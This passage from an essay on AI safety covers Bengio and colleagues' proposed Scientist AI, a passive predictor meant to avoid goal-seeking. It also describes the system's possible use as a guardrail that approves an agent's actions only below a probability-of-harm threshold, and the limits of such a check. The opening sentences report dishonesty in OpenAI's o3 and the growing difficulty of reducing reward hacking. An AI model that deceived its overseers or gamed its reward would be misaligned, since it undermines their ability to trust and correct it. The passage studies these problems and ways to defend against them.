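Byrnes may have been too optimistic about language models. In a comment on his 2025 post, he expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 very soon, without new ideas. More than a year later, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

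### A learner that does not act

Others would rather avoid building such agents. A group led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposes an alternative called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. Its training objective would not depend on interaction with the world, so it could not improve its score by changing what it observed. In this design, the passivity that critics of language models regard as a weakness is meant to make the system safer.

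Bengio and colleagues do not consider passive training safe in itself. A model that imitates people may also pick up their capacity for deception and instinct for self-preservation. Their proposed Scientist AI would therefore learn to explain human behaviour instead of copying it. Even a pure forecaster could influence events, for instance if its prediction about an election changed how people voted. To prevent this, it could predict what would happen in an imaginary world where it doesn't exist.

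The system could still help choose what to learn next. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, which people could then carry out. In principle, the results would be as informative as if the system had done the experiments itself, provided it had an exact record of what happened. This might work well for a drug trial that takes years anyway, but it would be impractical for something like AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games if someone had to approve every move.

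Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents that do explore. It would estimate the probability of harm from each action $a$ that an agent proposed, and allow the action only if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid do(a)) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable risk. This would provide the missing costs in the constrained version of safe exploration, but the limit would have to be extremely low. If every action carried a risk of one in 100,000, a million of them would still cause ten accidents on average. At one in a billion, the chance of any accident would be about 0.1 per cent.

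Bengio and colleagues present a research plan, not a working system, so nobody knows whether Scientist AI could estimate such small risks reliably. The risk of an untried action would be especially hard to estimate, because its data may contain nothing similar. A cautious guardrail would then block the action, even though an explorer might learn more from it than from anything familiar.
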